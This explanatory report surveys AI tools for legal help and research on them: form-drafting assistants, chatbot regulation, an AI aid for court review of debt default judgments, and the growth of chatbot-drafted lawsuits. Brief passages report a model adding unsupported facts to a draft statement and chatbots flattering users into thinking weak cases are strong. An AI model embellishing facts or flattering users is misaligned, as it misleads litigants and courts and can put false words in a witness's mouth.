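For decades, people have filled in legal forms by answering fixed questionnaires. In the US, LawHelp Interactive produces over a million free sets of documents a year this way. The questionnaires work well for names, dates and tick-boxes, but they give little help with long answers. For instance, someone seeking a domestic violence order in Washington State reaches an empty box halfway through and has to describe the abuse without help.

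*In With the Old* (Lauritsen and Westermann, 2025) proposes adding an LLM at that point to ask questions and draft the account. The researchers tested the idea with GPT-4o on 15 flawed texts: five complaints about a rented flat, five sale contracts and five employment contracts. The model compared each text with written requirements, asked for missing details, and rewrote the text using answers the researchers supplied. The rewritten texts met the requirements for all five complaints and four of the sale contracts, but only one of the employment contracts. The employment contracts had a template with fixed wording, which the model often altered by adding dates or changing numbers.

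The model invented no facts by Lauritsen and Westermann's lenient definition. Given a note that a leak had ruined a computer, it added that the computer was essential to the tenant's work and personal life. This might pass as advocacy in a complaint, but in a sworn statement it could attribute to a witness something the witness never said. Lauritsen and Westermann recommend that designers consider preparing such drafts for human review instead of using them directly. Newer models probably follow templates better than GPT-4o, but ordinary software already preserves fixed wording exactly. It makes sense to use that software for the fixed parts and an LLM for the story, and then have a person check the story against what happened.

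*A Summer of Site Visits* (Frank, 2026) describes a similar tool, the Litigant Portal, which the non-profit Free Law Project is developing with courts in Ohio, Arizona and North Dakota. The portal helps people without lawyers prepare court forms. They can either follow fixed steps or use an AI assistant that draws on the same court-provided content.

Narrow tasks suit AI because lawyers can write down most of the right answers in advance and test the chatbot against them. The same questions also recur, so one correction helps many people. *LegalWebAgent* (Tan and Benyekhlef, 2025) tested three models that could operate a web browser on 15 legal tasks in Québec, and they completed 80% to 86.7% of the tasks. All three found the right rental dispute office and filled in a form on a practice website, but none could find a court decision that met several search conditions at once. The test was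 small and included only one form.

Whether to accept a settlement or contest a will is a different kind of question, because the answer depends on the evidence and on how much risk the person is willing to take. Even a narrow subject can be difficult. AVA, which handles one type of case in one state, took over a year to build.

### Legal advice and unlicensed practice

Rules against practising law without a licence aim to protect the public from incompetent or dishonest advisers. To comply, legal chatbots generally offer information rather than advice. Beagle+ can explain a person's rights, discuss options and suggest next steps, but it cannot tell them what to do or assure them that the information applies to them. AVA cannot predict the outcome of a case or review a completed form. JusticeBot reports what judges decided in the past but makes no prediction about the user's case.

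If a user asks AVA whether they need to go to court, the chatbot first asks about the type of probate and the value of the estate. Those questions make the answer more useful, but they also bring it closer to legal advice. Lauritsen and Westermann expect some lawyers to object that a chatbot that helps litigants write factual statements is practising law or coaching a witness. But a chatbot that avoids anything close to advice leaves users to apply the law to their own facts, which is difficult for lay people.

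New York's Senate has considered a bill, S7263, that would bar chatbots from giving any "substantive" response that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it (Yolin, 2026, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*). The bill covers law and several other licensed professions. Users could sue whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not a developer that only licenses the underlying technology. A charity that ran something like Beagle+ in New York could therefore be liable even if another company supplied the model. According to the law firm Dechert, users could recover their actual damages, plus legal costs if the violation was wilful, and a notice that they were talking to AI would not remove liability. Dechert contrasts the bill with laws in Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee, which cover fewer professions.

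The New York bill's sponsors argue that only licensed humans should give professional advice, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. A commentary, Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), accepts that a chatbot posing as a lawyer is a real danger but argues that the bill is vague and goes far beyond impersonation. Operators would have to guess which answers a court might hold them liable for, and a cautious operator might remove accurate and useful answers. The bill had not passed when it went to the Senate Rules Committee in June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025).

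### The objection that review costs access

Critics of mandatory review argue that it can leave people with no help at all because reviewers are scarce. Most people who use a free legal chatbot could not have hired a lawyer, so the fair comparison is with the help they would otherwise have had. If a lawyer had to approve every answer, people who asked questions at midnight would have to wait. Delays before launch also leave people without help, as when bereaved families had to manage without AVA during the extra year that Alaska spent on it.

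A simple calculation shows how strong this argument can be. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong, *b* the benefit of a right answer and *h* the harm of a wrong one, both compared with no answer. Unreviewed answers do more good than harm on average when (1 − *e*) × *b* is greater than *e* × *h*. If 1% of answers are wrong, people are better off without the chatbot only if a wrong answer does more than 99 times as much harm as a right one does good. This threshold falls to nine times if 10% are wrong and to about 2.3 times if 30% are wrong.

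The calculation requires knowing the error rate, though, which an operator cannot learn without having someone check answers. It also assumes that users would otherwise have no help. AVA's users could read the court's self-help pages, and some people with no answer would keep looking but might stop if they got a confident wrong one. The harm from a wrong answer can also far exceed the benefit of a right one if someone misses a deadline that a court will not extend.

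The objection is strongest against a rule that a lawyer must approve every answer. It is weaker against testing before launch and reading a sample of conversations afterwards, since neither makes users wait for a reply. The small organisation behind Beagle+ has done both. Approval before filing is easier to justify when a draft will become a sworn statement, because the person may be unable to take it back. LawHelp Interactive already lets a legal aid lawyer or other advocate review and edit a user's answers.

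Training more non-lawyers could also ease the shortage of human help. *New program to train "community justice workers" to help Montanans* (Ambarian, 2026) describes a programme that trains people to assist in civil cases such as evictions. Workers like these might eventually check AI drafts too, if the rules on unlicensed practice allow it.

Even light review is a burden for small organisations. *Validating AI Through Evaluation* (Porcaro, D'Antuono et al., 2026) reports that groups running legal information websites face enormous pressure from funders and partners to adopt AI, while checking its quality remains a critical challenge. The People's Law School published its 42 questions and graded answers so that others would not have to start from scratch. Groups elsewhere will still need lawyers to write answers under their own law. They may also want to keep some questions private, because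 a model trained on a published test may do better on it than on the questions people bring.

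## Debt judgments in Los Angeles: AI that helps court staff review cases

AVA and Beagle+ can help only people who look for information. Most people sued over a debt in California never respond, so the court decides their cases on the creditor's papers alone. Researchers at Stanford worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, to build an AI tool that helps court staff check those papers. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues describe the tool, the Default Assistant, and test it with law students. They also audit judgments that the court had granted without it.

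### How a debt buyer gets a default judgment

When someone stops paying a credit card bill, the bank eventually writes off the balance as a loss, or "charges it off". It may then sell the debt to a debt buyer, a company that tries to collect it for profit. The debt may have several owners before one of them sues, and by then there may be little paperwork. According to the Debt Collection Lab, a research group, the person who signs the sworn statement supporting the claim may know nothing about the account.

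The defendant has 30 days to file a written answer. If the defendant does not respond, the debt buyer can ask the court for a default judgment in its favor. If the court grants it, the debt buyer can take money from the defendant's bank account or up to 20% of each week's pay, according to Pew (2026), a research and policy non-profit.

Defendants respond in only 6% of debt cases at the Los Angeles court, according to Worledge and colleagues, who cite Johnson Raba's *One-Sided Litigation* (2023), a study of 2.2 million California court records. Debt Collection Lab's *Los Angeles County* covers 104,807 more recent debt suits, in which 97.6% of defendants had no lawyer and 58.5% of cases ended in default judgment.

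Responding costs money and takes some legal knowledge. California Courts' *Respond to a debt lawsuit* tells defendants to expect a filing fee of $225 to $450, unless they apply for a waiver, and to name a legal defence. Losing a job is not a defence, even if it explains why someone can't pay. Some defendants never receive the papers, and others may see no point in contesting a debt they owe. It is unclear how much each reason contributes to defendants not responding. Pew (2023) found that people who respond are 55% more likely to have their case dismissed, although people with a good defence are presumably more likely to respond.

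Under California's Fair Debt Buying Practices Act, which took effect in 2014, a court must refuse a default judgment against an absent defendant if the debt buyer has not met the Act's requirements, even if nobody objects (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Court staff therefore have to do some of the checking that a defendant's lawyer would otherwise do.

Worledge and colleagues group that checking into seven requirements. The complaint must state the balance at charge-off, the date of the last payment, the debtor's last known address and every later owner of the debt. Business records must support each of these, under a sworn declaration from someone with personal knowledge of the records. The file must also include a contract or statement showing that the defendant agreed to the debt, and the debt buyer cannot request more than it asked for in the complaint.

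The court sends as many as 30,000 debt default requests a year for manual review. Its research attorneys, the staff lawyers who assist judges, spend about four minutes on each. An average file has about 55 pages, some of them scanned images, which leaves less than five seconds a page.

### What the audit found

To find out what this review misses, Worledge and colleagues had law students check 188 debt-buyer cases from 2023 and 2024 in which the court had granted default judgment. The students followed guidelines the researchers had written with judges and research attorneys. They took 14 minutes per case on average, more than three times as long as court staff. Three students checked each case separately, and the majority view on each requirement counted as correct.

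They found that the court should have refused judgment outright in 4% of the cases, for example because the debt buyer had sued too late or had left out essential evidence. In 10%, it should have reduced the amount. In 32%, it should have required the debt buyer to amend its papers first, usually to fix a technical fault such as an address that the records did not support.

The sample included 92 requests for judgment, six of which had defects serious enough to require refusal. Human review stopped none of those six, and the court refused none of the 92 on the grounds in the audit. Even an imperfect AI tool would be an improvement if it helped staff find half of such defects.

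The percentages are uncertain. Four per cent of 188 is about eight cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 8%. An earlier draft of the study, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), used 100 granted judgments and also found that the court should have refused 4%, but its figures were 4% for reductions and 37% for amendments. The student checkers also disagreed on some points, including the charge-off balance, where their agreement was only moderate after allowing for chance.

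Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court may enter over a thousand erroneous debt judgments a year. Four per cent of 30,000 requests would be 1,200, but those requests appear to include banks suing over their own loans, which the debt-buyer law does not cover. However, judgments for too much money are also errors, and the audit found more than twice as many of those. A thousand is therefore a reasonable guess.

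The three types of error also have different consequences for the defendant. Refusing a judgment can protect the defendant's wages, and reducing it saves them money. An amendment may only delay the judgment, but Schwartz (2026), a California judge, notes in *Can AI reduce the work it creates?* that some defects require a lawyer to amend the complaint, serve it again and start over, which would give the defendant another chance to respond.

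### How the Default Assistant works

The Default Assistant first uses scanning software to convert each page of the case file, including any tables, to text. It stores the pages separately in a vector database like the one behind Beagle+. It then works through a list of narrow questions, such as whether the complaint gives a date of last payment. For each question, it retrieves the four or ten pages closest in meaning.

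Next, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, picks out the quotes and tables needed to answer the question. Before the model answers, ordinary software searches the file for each quote, allowing for small mismatches such as differences in spacing. The software replaces each quote it finds with the exact words from the file and discards the rest.

GPT-4.1 then uses the surviving quotes to recommend "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation and numbered citations. The reviewer can click a citation to open the original page, where the tool highlights the passage when it can. If a case fails any of the narrow questions under a requirement, it fails that requirement. Staff attorneys and judges still make the decision.

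Many AI products write the answer and its citations together, or look for sources afterwards. Earlier research that Worledge and colleagues cite found that models made fewer unsupported claims when they chose their evidence first. Searching the file for each quote also prevents the tool from citing passages that aren't there, a kind of hallucination that has embarrassed lawyers in court.

Like other RAG systems, the tool can still miss a relevant page or misinterpret a genuine quote. The software also checks quotes against its own scanned text, so if it has read a 3 as an 8 in a date, the wrong date will pass. A reviewer could notice that mistake by looking at the original page. Newer models would probably misinterpret fewer documents than GPT-4.1, but they would depend on the same scans and retrieval.

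### The trial with 66 law students

Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 law students for a four-hour session and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the Default Assistant. All the students first had 80 minutes of training, which the researchers had designed with a court research attorney who specialises in default judgments. Each student then received 12 cases and had up to ten minutes for each. If time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. Both groups saw the same files and checklist, but only the group using the Default Assistant saw the AI's recommendations and citations.

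The comparison used 204 case reviews from each group. With the Default Assistant, average accuracy per requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and average time per requirement fell by 25.9%, or 12.8 seconds. Both differences were statistically significant. For seven requirements, that works out to nearly six minutes without AI and a little over four minutes with it, so students with AI took about as long per case as court staff already take without it.

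The table gives the accuracy that Worledge and colleagues found for each requirement.

| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 34% |
| Balance at charge-off | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 31% |
| Later owners of the debt | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 18% |
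| Agreement to the debt | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 30% |
| Request matches complaint | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 24% |

Accuracy improved most on the date, the balance and the address, and only those three improvements were individually statistically significant. Reviewers have to search many pages for each of these facts but can confirm it quickly once they see where it is. The time savings were not statistically significant for checking agreement to the debt or identifying the debt's later owners. Evidence of agreement is usually in one predictable place, so it takes little searching to find, while tracing a debt through several owners takes reasoning that a highlighted quote cannot replace.

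The AI alone was more accurate than the students alone on all seven requirements. Students using the AI were more accurate than the AI alone on six, but only by one to three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. On the seventh, whether the request matched the complaint, the AI alone was more accurate than students using it.

On these figures, a court that cared only about average accuracy would lose little by letting the AI decide, which weakens the case for human review purely as a way to catch errors. But the need for accountability remains, and an average doesn't show which errors the reviewer catches, and this matters a great deal in debt cases.

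### An example: the date of the last payment

California gives creditors four years to sue on a written contract, according to Justia's *2020 California Code* (2020). After that, nobody may sue to collect the debt, as Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 337* explains. In these cases, reviewers count the four years from the last payment, so an error in that date can make an expired debt look valid.

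In one screen from the study, the Default Assistant reports that the debt buyer has given a last payment date of 4 December 2022, and cites a sentence on page 2 of the complaint. The reviewer begins by opening that page and finds the date within a few seconds, but this confirms only that the debt buyer claims this date. She must also check whether the account records attached to the sworn declaration show the same payment, and then compare the date with the day the debt buyer filed the suit.

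If the records show that the last payment was in March 2019 and the debt buyer sued in June 2023, the limit ran out three months before the suit, and the court should refuse judgment. A reviewer who checked only the first citation would find the quote accurate and approve the expired claim.

In the trial, accuracy on this requirement rose from 0.78 without AI to 0.88 with it. Of the 204 reviews in each group, students without AI got 45 wrong and students with AI got 24 wrong, which is the 47% reduction in errors that Worledge and colleagues report.

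Of the 45 errors that students in the study made without AI, 42 were wrong rejections of valid claims and three were missed defects. With AI, there were 23 wrong rejections and one missed defect. So 19 of the 21 errors avoided would have hurt the debt buyer, and two would have hurt the defendant.

Court staff, by contrast, reject almost nothing, so there are few wrong rejections for the tool to prevent. Worledge and colleagues suggest that the tool may help court staff more than it helped the students, who were quick to reject cases, because staff miss more defects. That is plausible, but the trial cannot confirm it because its unaided reviewers were already suspicious of the cases.

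The evidence of a benefit to defendants is better for the requirement where accuracy changed least. Students caught 11 of 18 cases in which the debt buyer had requested too much when they worked without AI, and 17 when they worked with it. Accuracy barely changed because wrong rejections also rose, from 13 to 18. A court might well accept five more false alarms, which a second look can resolve, to stop six excessive judgments. For defects that should have blocked judgment entirely, students caught eight of 11 without AI and nine with it.

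### Measuring over-reliance

Over-reliance is hard to measure because nobody can see what a reviewer would have decided without the AI. Worledge and colleagues estimate it by comparing students who had the AI with students who didn't. For each requirement, they take every case in which the AI's recommendation was wrong and count how many each group got right. If the students without AI got more right, the difference is the measure of over-reliance.

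Suppose the AI is wrong in 20 cases. Students without it get 15 of them right, and students with it get 12 right. The students with AI corrected most of its mistakes, but in three cases the recommendation seems to have led them to get wrong what they would probably have gotten right alone.

The trial's results followed this pattern. On several requirements, students with AI caught most of its mistakes but did slightly worse on those cases than students without it. When the AI's recommendation was correct, students with AI often got cases right that the other group got wrong, and these gains outweighed the losses. The estimates of over-reliance are rough because the AI made only about 100 wrong recommendations across all seven requirements, and just a handful on some of them.

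Another approach is to ask the same person twice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then saw an AI answer with sources and could change their own. When the doctors had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time. This method shows who switched from right to wrong. But people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, which may make them less likely to defer to it. Court staff using the Default Assistant would see its recommendation from the start.

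### Why citations can help more than explanations

An AI tool can support a recommendation by explaining its reasoning or by pointing to evidence. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps a person verify the answer. In the paper's example, if an AI tells a person only that there is a way through a maze, she has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can check whether the path crosses a wall.

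Most explanations, unlike that path, don't let the user check the answer. A tool might list the factors that most influenced its answer, which tells the user something about the tool but not whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld reviewed 29 experimental tasks and found only five in which explanations clearly helped people and AI together outperform either alone. In all five, the explanation let people verify the answer. They sorted the explanations themselves after the results were published, so the pattern is suggestive but doesn't test their theory.

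An experiment with 308 American adults supports part of it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave people hard factual questions along with an AI's answers, some of them wrong. When the AI gave only an answer, people agreed with wrong answers 78.2% of the time. Adding an explanation raised this to 82.8%, while adding links to sources alone lowered it to 68.2%. With both, it was 76.9%, so the explanation cancelled most of the benefit of the sources. The Default Assistant also displays both, so it is worth testing a version that shows only the recommendation and the quotes.

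Sources help only if people read them, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. More people may read sources that are easier to reach. In a fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which made the evidence easy to open, 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim. Some used them to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. The Default Assistant similarly takes the reviewer straight to the right page, whereas AVA's links lead to web pages that the user must read through.

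The study of dermatology doctors suggests that citations that seem to fit can mislead reviewers. When the doctors were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where none of the AI's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only eight of 23 where they thought one did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign convincing citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Still, a reviewer has good reason to be less wary when she sees a supporting quote, and this will sometimes be a mistake. The Default Assistant confirms that a quote is in the file, but only the reviewer can decide whether it proves that the requirement is met.

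A "Satisfied" finding is also easier to check than a "Not Satisfied" one. The reviewer can check the first by opening the cited page, but to confirm that evidence is missing she may have to search all 55 pages. This difference favours the absent defendant, because a wrong "Satisfied" is the error that leads to an unjust judgment, while a wrong "Not Satisfied" delays a debt buyer, which has a lawyer to complain about it. However, staff under time pressure may tire of wrong "Not Satisfied" findings and start to dismiss the tool's warnings.

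### The test with changed names

Worledge and colleagues also checked whether the Default Assistant treated defendants differently by race or sex. They ran each of 155 cases eight times, each time replacing the defendant's name throughout the file with a different one that Americans tend to associate with Asian, Black, Hispanic or white men or women. Average accuracy differed between groups by no more than 0.76 percentage points, and a statistical test indicated that every difference was within two points.

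This result is reassuring for a tool that mostly looks up dates, sums and signatures. Smart Assist, which had to interpret people's own descriptions of their problems, showed larger gaps between groups. But Worledge and colleagues changed only names in their test, and an address or a list of purchases can also suggest a person's background. They also tested the AI without a human reviewer, so the result does not rule out bias in how reviewers respond to its recommendations.

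### From the simulation to the court

Court staff have often reviewed hundreds of cases, so they may notice a suspicious record faster than the students did. But they have about four minutes per case, while the students had ten, and the court's standard procedure does not include the checklist that both groups of students used. The checklist may have improved accuracy by itself, and the court could adopt one without AI.

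The cases also had few defects to find. None of the 204 had a faulty declaration or lacked evidence of agreement to the debt, and only six had a fault in the chain of ownership. The high scores on these requirements show mainly that students and AI could approve good paperwork.

Four hours is too short to show how staff behave once they are used to a tool. After months of mostly correct recommendations, they may stop opening the citations. Judges who use risk scores in criminal cases have had far longer to form such habits. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court. According to Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026), the university has provided new funding to pilot the tool there, but there are no field results yet. As with Caddy, blind second checks of a random sample would show whether reviewers were missing errors.

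If the tool is wrong about a type of document, it may repeat the mistake in thousands of cases. Schwartz supports AI review of default requests because the questions are structured and a judge can follow links to the record. But he warns that a court-wide tool can repeat a mistake far more consistently than a single judge would. The requirements may also change, as several Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay, meaning statements by people who do not testify. Worledge and colleagues designed the tool so that developers can change one requirement without rebuilding the rest, but the court would still need someone with the skill to do it.

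Debt buyers can use AI too. Schwartz proposes tools that would let lawyers find defects before they file, so the court would not have to review the same case repeatedly. The tools would also produce cleaner paperwork for uncontested claims, and Worledge and colleagues expect that AI may lead debt buyers to file more such claims.

Even a perfect check of the file would miss defences that only the defendant can raise. California Courts gives two examples of defences: the creditor waited too long to sue, or failed to credit all the defendant's payments. A reviewer can often tell from the records that the creditor sued too late, but may have no way to discover uncredited payments unless the defendant comes forward, so courts also have to make it easier to respond. Some states let people sued over a debt turn up on a set date without filing an answer. The consulting firm January Advisors projected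 that the same change in California would bring 5,000 to 12,400 more people to court, according to Pew.

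## People who go to court with a general-purpose chatbot and no lawyer

Most people sued over a debt never go to court, but many more Americans have started lawsuits without a lawyer since chatbots became widely available. A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT can draft a complaint, the document that begins a lawsuit, in minutes. Nobody with legal training has to read it before the litigant files it, so the opposing side's lawyer may well be the first lawyer to check it for mistakes.

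### The rise in federal lawsuits without a lawyer

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) analysed about 2.8 million civil cases that people and companies filed in US federal courts from fiscal year 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs represented themselves in 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and in 16.94% afterwards. By the last quarter of fiscal 2025, the share had reached 22.30%.

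Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT's release and 6,423 after it, while cases with lawyers fell only slightly, from 31,654 to 30,637. Much of the growth therefore probably came from people who would not otherwise have sued. The share of cases filed by self-represented plaintiffs had been almost flat for years. It did not jump when ChatGPT came out, but then climbed by about three percentage points a year, as it might if people were slowly discovering a new tool. The share rose from 28.16% to 35.60% in civil rights cases but fell in immigration and Social Security cases.

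Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found much the same rise in overlapping data, from a long-run average of 11% to 16.8% in fiscal 2025. In their data, cases in which only the plaintiff was self-represented rose from an average of 19,705 a year in 2015 to 2022 to 39,167 in 2025. Cases in which only the defendant was self-represented fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Chatbots may be helping people to sue, but these figures show no sign that chatbots are bringing more people to court to defend themselves.

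Neither study can prove that AI caused the rise, because everyone gained access to chatbots at the same time, leaving no comparison group. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers household debt, which reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, as one alternative explanation. Debt explains the rise poorly, because people who fall behind on their debts usually end up as defendants, and the growth was among plaintiffs. The share of self-represented litigants with a fee waiver also fell, from 42.3% to 35.9%, according to Cohen-Sasson.

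The other explanation is that federal agencies stopped enforcing the law on people's behalf. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions by October 2025. People who lost that protection may have sued for themselves, which could account for some of the steep rise in 2025. But self-represented filings had already reached 31,478 in fiscal 2024, before the change of administration, compared with a long-run average of 23,210. AI very likely explains part of the growth, though nobody has measured how much.

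### Detecting AI in a complaint

Cohen-Sasson could not see who had used AI, so he looked for signs of it in the text of 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs. The complaints came from civil rights cases and a group of cases under other federal statutes, where the rise was especially steep.

Cohen-Sasson measured three traits that earlier research associates with AI writing: more even sentence lengths than in human writing, more frequent use of certain words, and less repetition within a short stretch of text. He ranked every complaint on each measure and flagged those whose ranks averaged above the 75th percentile.

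The method also flagged some complaints from before ChatGPT, because some people write like this without AI. Cohen-Sasson therefore subtracted the earlier rate from the later one. Among complaints that plaintiffs wrote freely, rather than on a court form, the difference was 13.9 percentage points, which is his estimate of the share with visible signs of AI drafting. A looser threshold for flagging complaints gives 15.4% and a stricter one 10.3%. The estimate leaves out anyone who asked a chatbot for ideas or research and then wrote the complaint in their own words, so total AI use could be much higher.

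Two findings give the method some support. The share of complaints it flagged rose almost in step with the number of ChatGPT users, and the three signs began to appear together in the same complaints more often than expected by chance.

Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI detector, Pangram, on 200 randomly chosen federal complaints for each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023 and 66 of the 800 since, including 18% of those from early 2026. The sample included complaints by lawyers, who were probably over-represented, so the 18% is not the share of self-represented plaintiffs who use AI. The law firm ArentFox Schiff presents it that way in an alert to businesses, *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*.

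Georgetown Law objects that detectors can fail on unfamiliar kinds of text and often flag people writing in a second language. The detector flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which is good evidence that it rarely raises false alarms on this kind of text. This is weaker evidence about people writing in a second language, since lawyers probably wrote most of those complaints.

### Why a higher dismissal rate does not show that AI did harm

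Among freely written complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, those that Cohen-Sasson flagged looked more like a lawyer's work, with a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.40 for the rest. Yet courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases that had ended, compared with 53.6% of the others. Flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant had answered (47.8% compared with 39.0%).

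AI might have made the complaints worse. Federal judges ask whether the facts in a complaint make the claim plausible, and citations do little to show that. A chatbot can write three pages on discrimination law for a warehouse worker who believes her employer fired her because of her race. But the judge will look for what her manager said, when he said it, and how the company treated white colleagues who did what she did, and only she can supply those facts. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, so one may have encouraged her to think a weak case was strong.

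But the gap could have appeared even if AI improved every complaint it was used to write. If drafting becomes easier, people will file some weak cases they would previously have given up on, and courts will dismiss more of those however well they are written. About 79% of flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the others. Flagged complaints were also more common in some parts of the country, and courts may differ in how readily they dismiss cases.

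Timing alone could also explain part of the gap. Cohen-Sasson could count only cases that had ended, and a court can dismiss a weak case within months, while one that survives may take years. AI-style drafting became more common over the period, so the flagged cases are newer on average, and the new cases that have already ended are disproportionately quick dismissals.

The flagged group also includes some people who wrote without AI. Subtracting the old rate corrects the 13.9% estimate for this, but it cannot remove their complaints from the group. A fair test would compare similar people with similar claims, with and without a chatbot's help.

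Among cases that reached a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged ones and 8.4% of the others. The first figure represents about three wins in 47 cases, which is too few to show a reliable difference.

### More settlements, and few wins

Shah and Levy dealt with the timing problem by giving every case the same 180 days to finish. They compared all cases with a self-represented party before and after AI arrived, whether or not the text looked AI-written. Of the cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% after. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, and losses fell from 19% to 13%. Self-represented parties won less than 1% of these cases in both periods.

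These results are compatible with Cohen-Sasson's. If one complaint in six shows signs of AI, and courts dismiss those 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate would rise by only a little over one point.

Georgetown Law argues that people without lawyers may be doing better, since they lose less often and settle more often. The increase in settlements is encouraging, but the fall in losses is partly offset by a rise in dismissals, which leave a plaintiff no better off.

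Settlements within 180 days also rose in number, from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900. If AI brought even some of those people to court, they got something they probably would not have had otherwise. The counts do not show how much they received, or whether some defendants paid just to avoid the cost of fighting. Levy told MLex, in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that it was still very rare for a self-represented litigant to win, and that it was unclear whether people were getting more justice in substance.

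Cohen-Sasson adds that being able to file can matter to people even if they lose, because a court has at least considered their complaint. This benefits people no lawyer would represent. But the people who benefit may not be the poorest. Flagged complaints were not significantly more likely than other complaints to come with a fee waiver (27.3% against 24.4%).

### What people ask, and what they leave out

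In 2023 Frank Bold, a Czech group that offers paid and free legal services, let the public ask GPT-4 legal questions. The model drew on the group's own articles to answer. Kuk and Harasta (2025), in *LLMs & Legal Aid*, studied 3,847 of these questions from 1,252 people. About 70% gave no facts about the person's situation. Half were no longer than 117 characters, and some were only a word or two, such as "rent" or "divorce".

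Some of the 70% of questions without facts may not have needed any, because about 65% of all questions asked for information about the law. The risky questions are those in which people ask what to do without saying what has happened. At least 196 of the 1,349 requests for advice, and probably many more, came without facts, because only 1,153 questions of any kind included them. Frank Bold's tool could not ask follow-up questions, because it gave one answer to each question. The counts are rough, because Kuk and Harasta had GPT-4o sort the questions and did not check the results.

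Other users wrote at great length and included personal details a lawyer would not have needed. Kuk and Harasta suspect these users did not know which facts mattered and were afraid of leaving one out.

People seem to want more personal help when they can hold a conversation. *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (Mohseni and Spanakis, 2026) examined 1,367 real chatbot conversations in English that touched on law, and in 71.1% of them the user wanted personal or practical guidance. Users most often asked about their own rights and options, such as whether a landlord could evict them. The two studies sorted requests differently, so their figures are not directly comparable, and neither shows what share of all chatbot use concerns law.

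### Why exam scores say little about these questions

Developers often measure legal AI with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Lou and Shin argue that these show how well a model does in the best conditions, when an expert has already picked out the relevant facts, put them in order and asked a clear legal question. Doing this from a client's confused story is a large part of a lawyer's job, and a person without a lawyer has to do it alone.

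In one experiment that Lou and Shin cite, lay people and lawyers wrote up the same facts for a mock online court. Retired judges, who did not know who had written each version, rated the lay versions lower overall, although some were very good. Lay writers were worse at reporting the details that mattered.

Better reasoning may not stop chatbots from guessing. One study found that training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at declining to answer when they should. A model may therefore improve at exams while becoming more likely to guess a missing date.

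Lou and Shin's own test used 100 multiple-choice questions in English from LEXam, a benchmark built from law school exams. Each had four possible answers. They gave them to three small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini, first as written and then in altered forms:

- They put a typing error in every second, third or fourth word.
- They placed 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery before the question and the same number after it.
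- They inserted two such sentences between each sentence of the question and between the answer choices.

Accuracy generally fell and the models' ranking changed, so the best model for a clean question may not be the best for a messy one. However, more typing errors did not always lower scores, and with only 100 questions, small differences could be due to chance.

The test also left out the hardest parts of a lay question. Its questions kept all the facts, and scenery is easy to tell apart from law. A real litigant might leave out the date a landlord served a notice and write at length about the landlord's rudeness, which seems relevant but may not be. The test's error rate was also unrealistic, since few people make an error in every fourth word. Lou and Shin's argument is stronger than their experiment, which shows at most that irrelevant changes can affect the answer.

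Newer benchmarks are starting to test whether models ask for missing details. *LexPilot* (2026) gives models incomplete questions like those lay people in China might bring to a civil lawyer. Another AI model plays the client and must withhold details unless the model being tested asks for them.

### Accuracy by place and type of problem

In late 2024, the accuracy of a chatbot's legal information depended heavily on where the user lived. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) turned 100 posts from a legal advice forum on Reddit into short questions about housing, work, family, and crime or traffic. The researchers put each question to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro three times, once as if from each of Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Each model had to answer, cite a law and summarise it. Two lawyers then looked up the cited laws and compared them with the summaries.

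The table gives the share of responses with any error and the share with a major one.

| City | Any error | Major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

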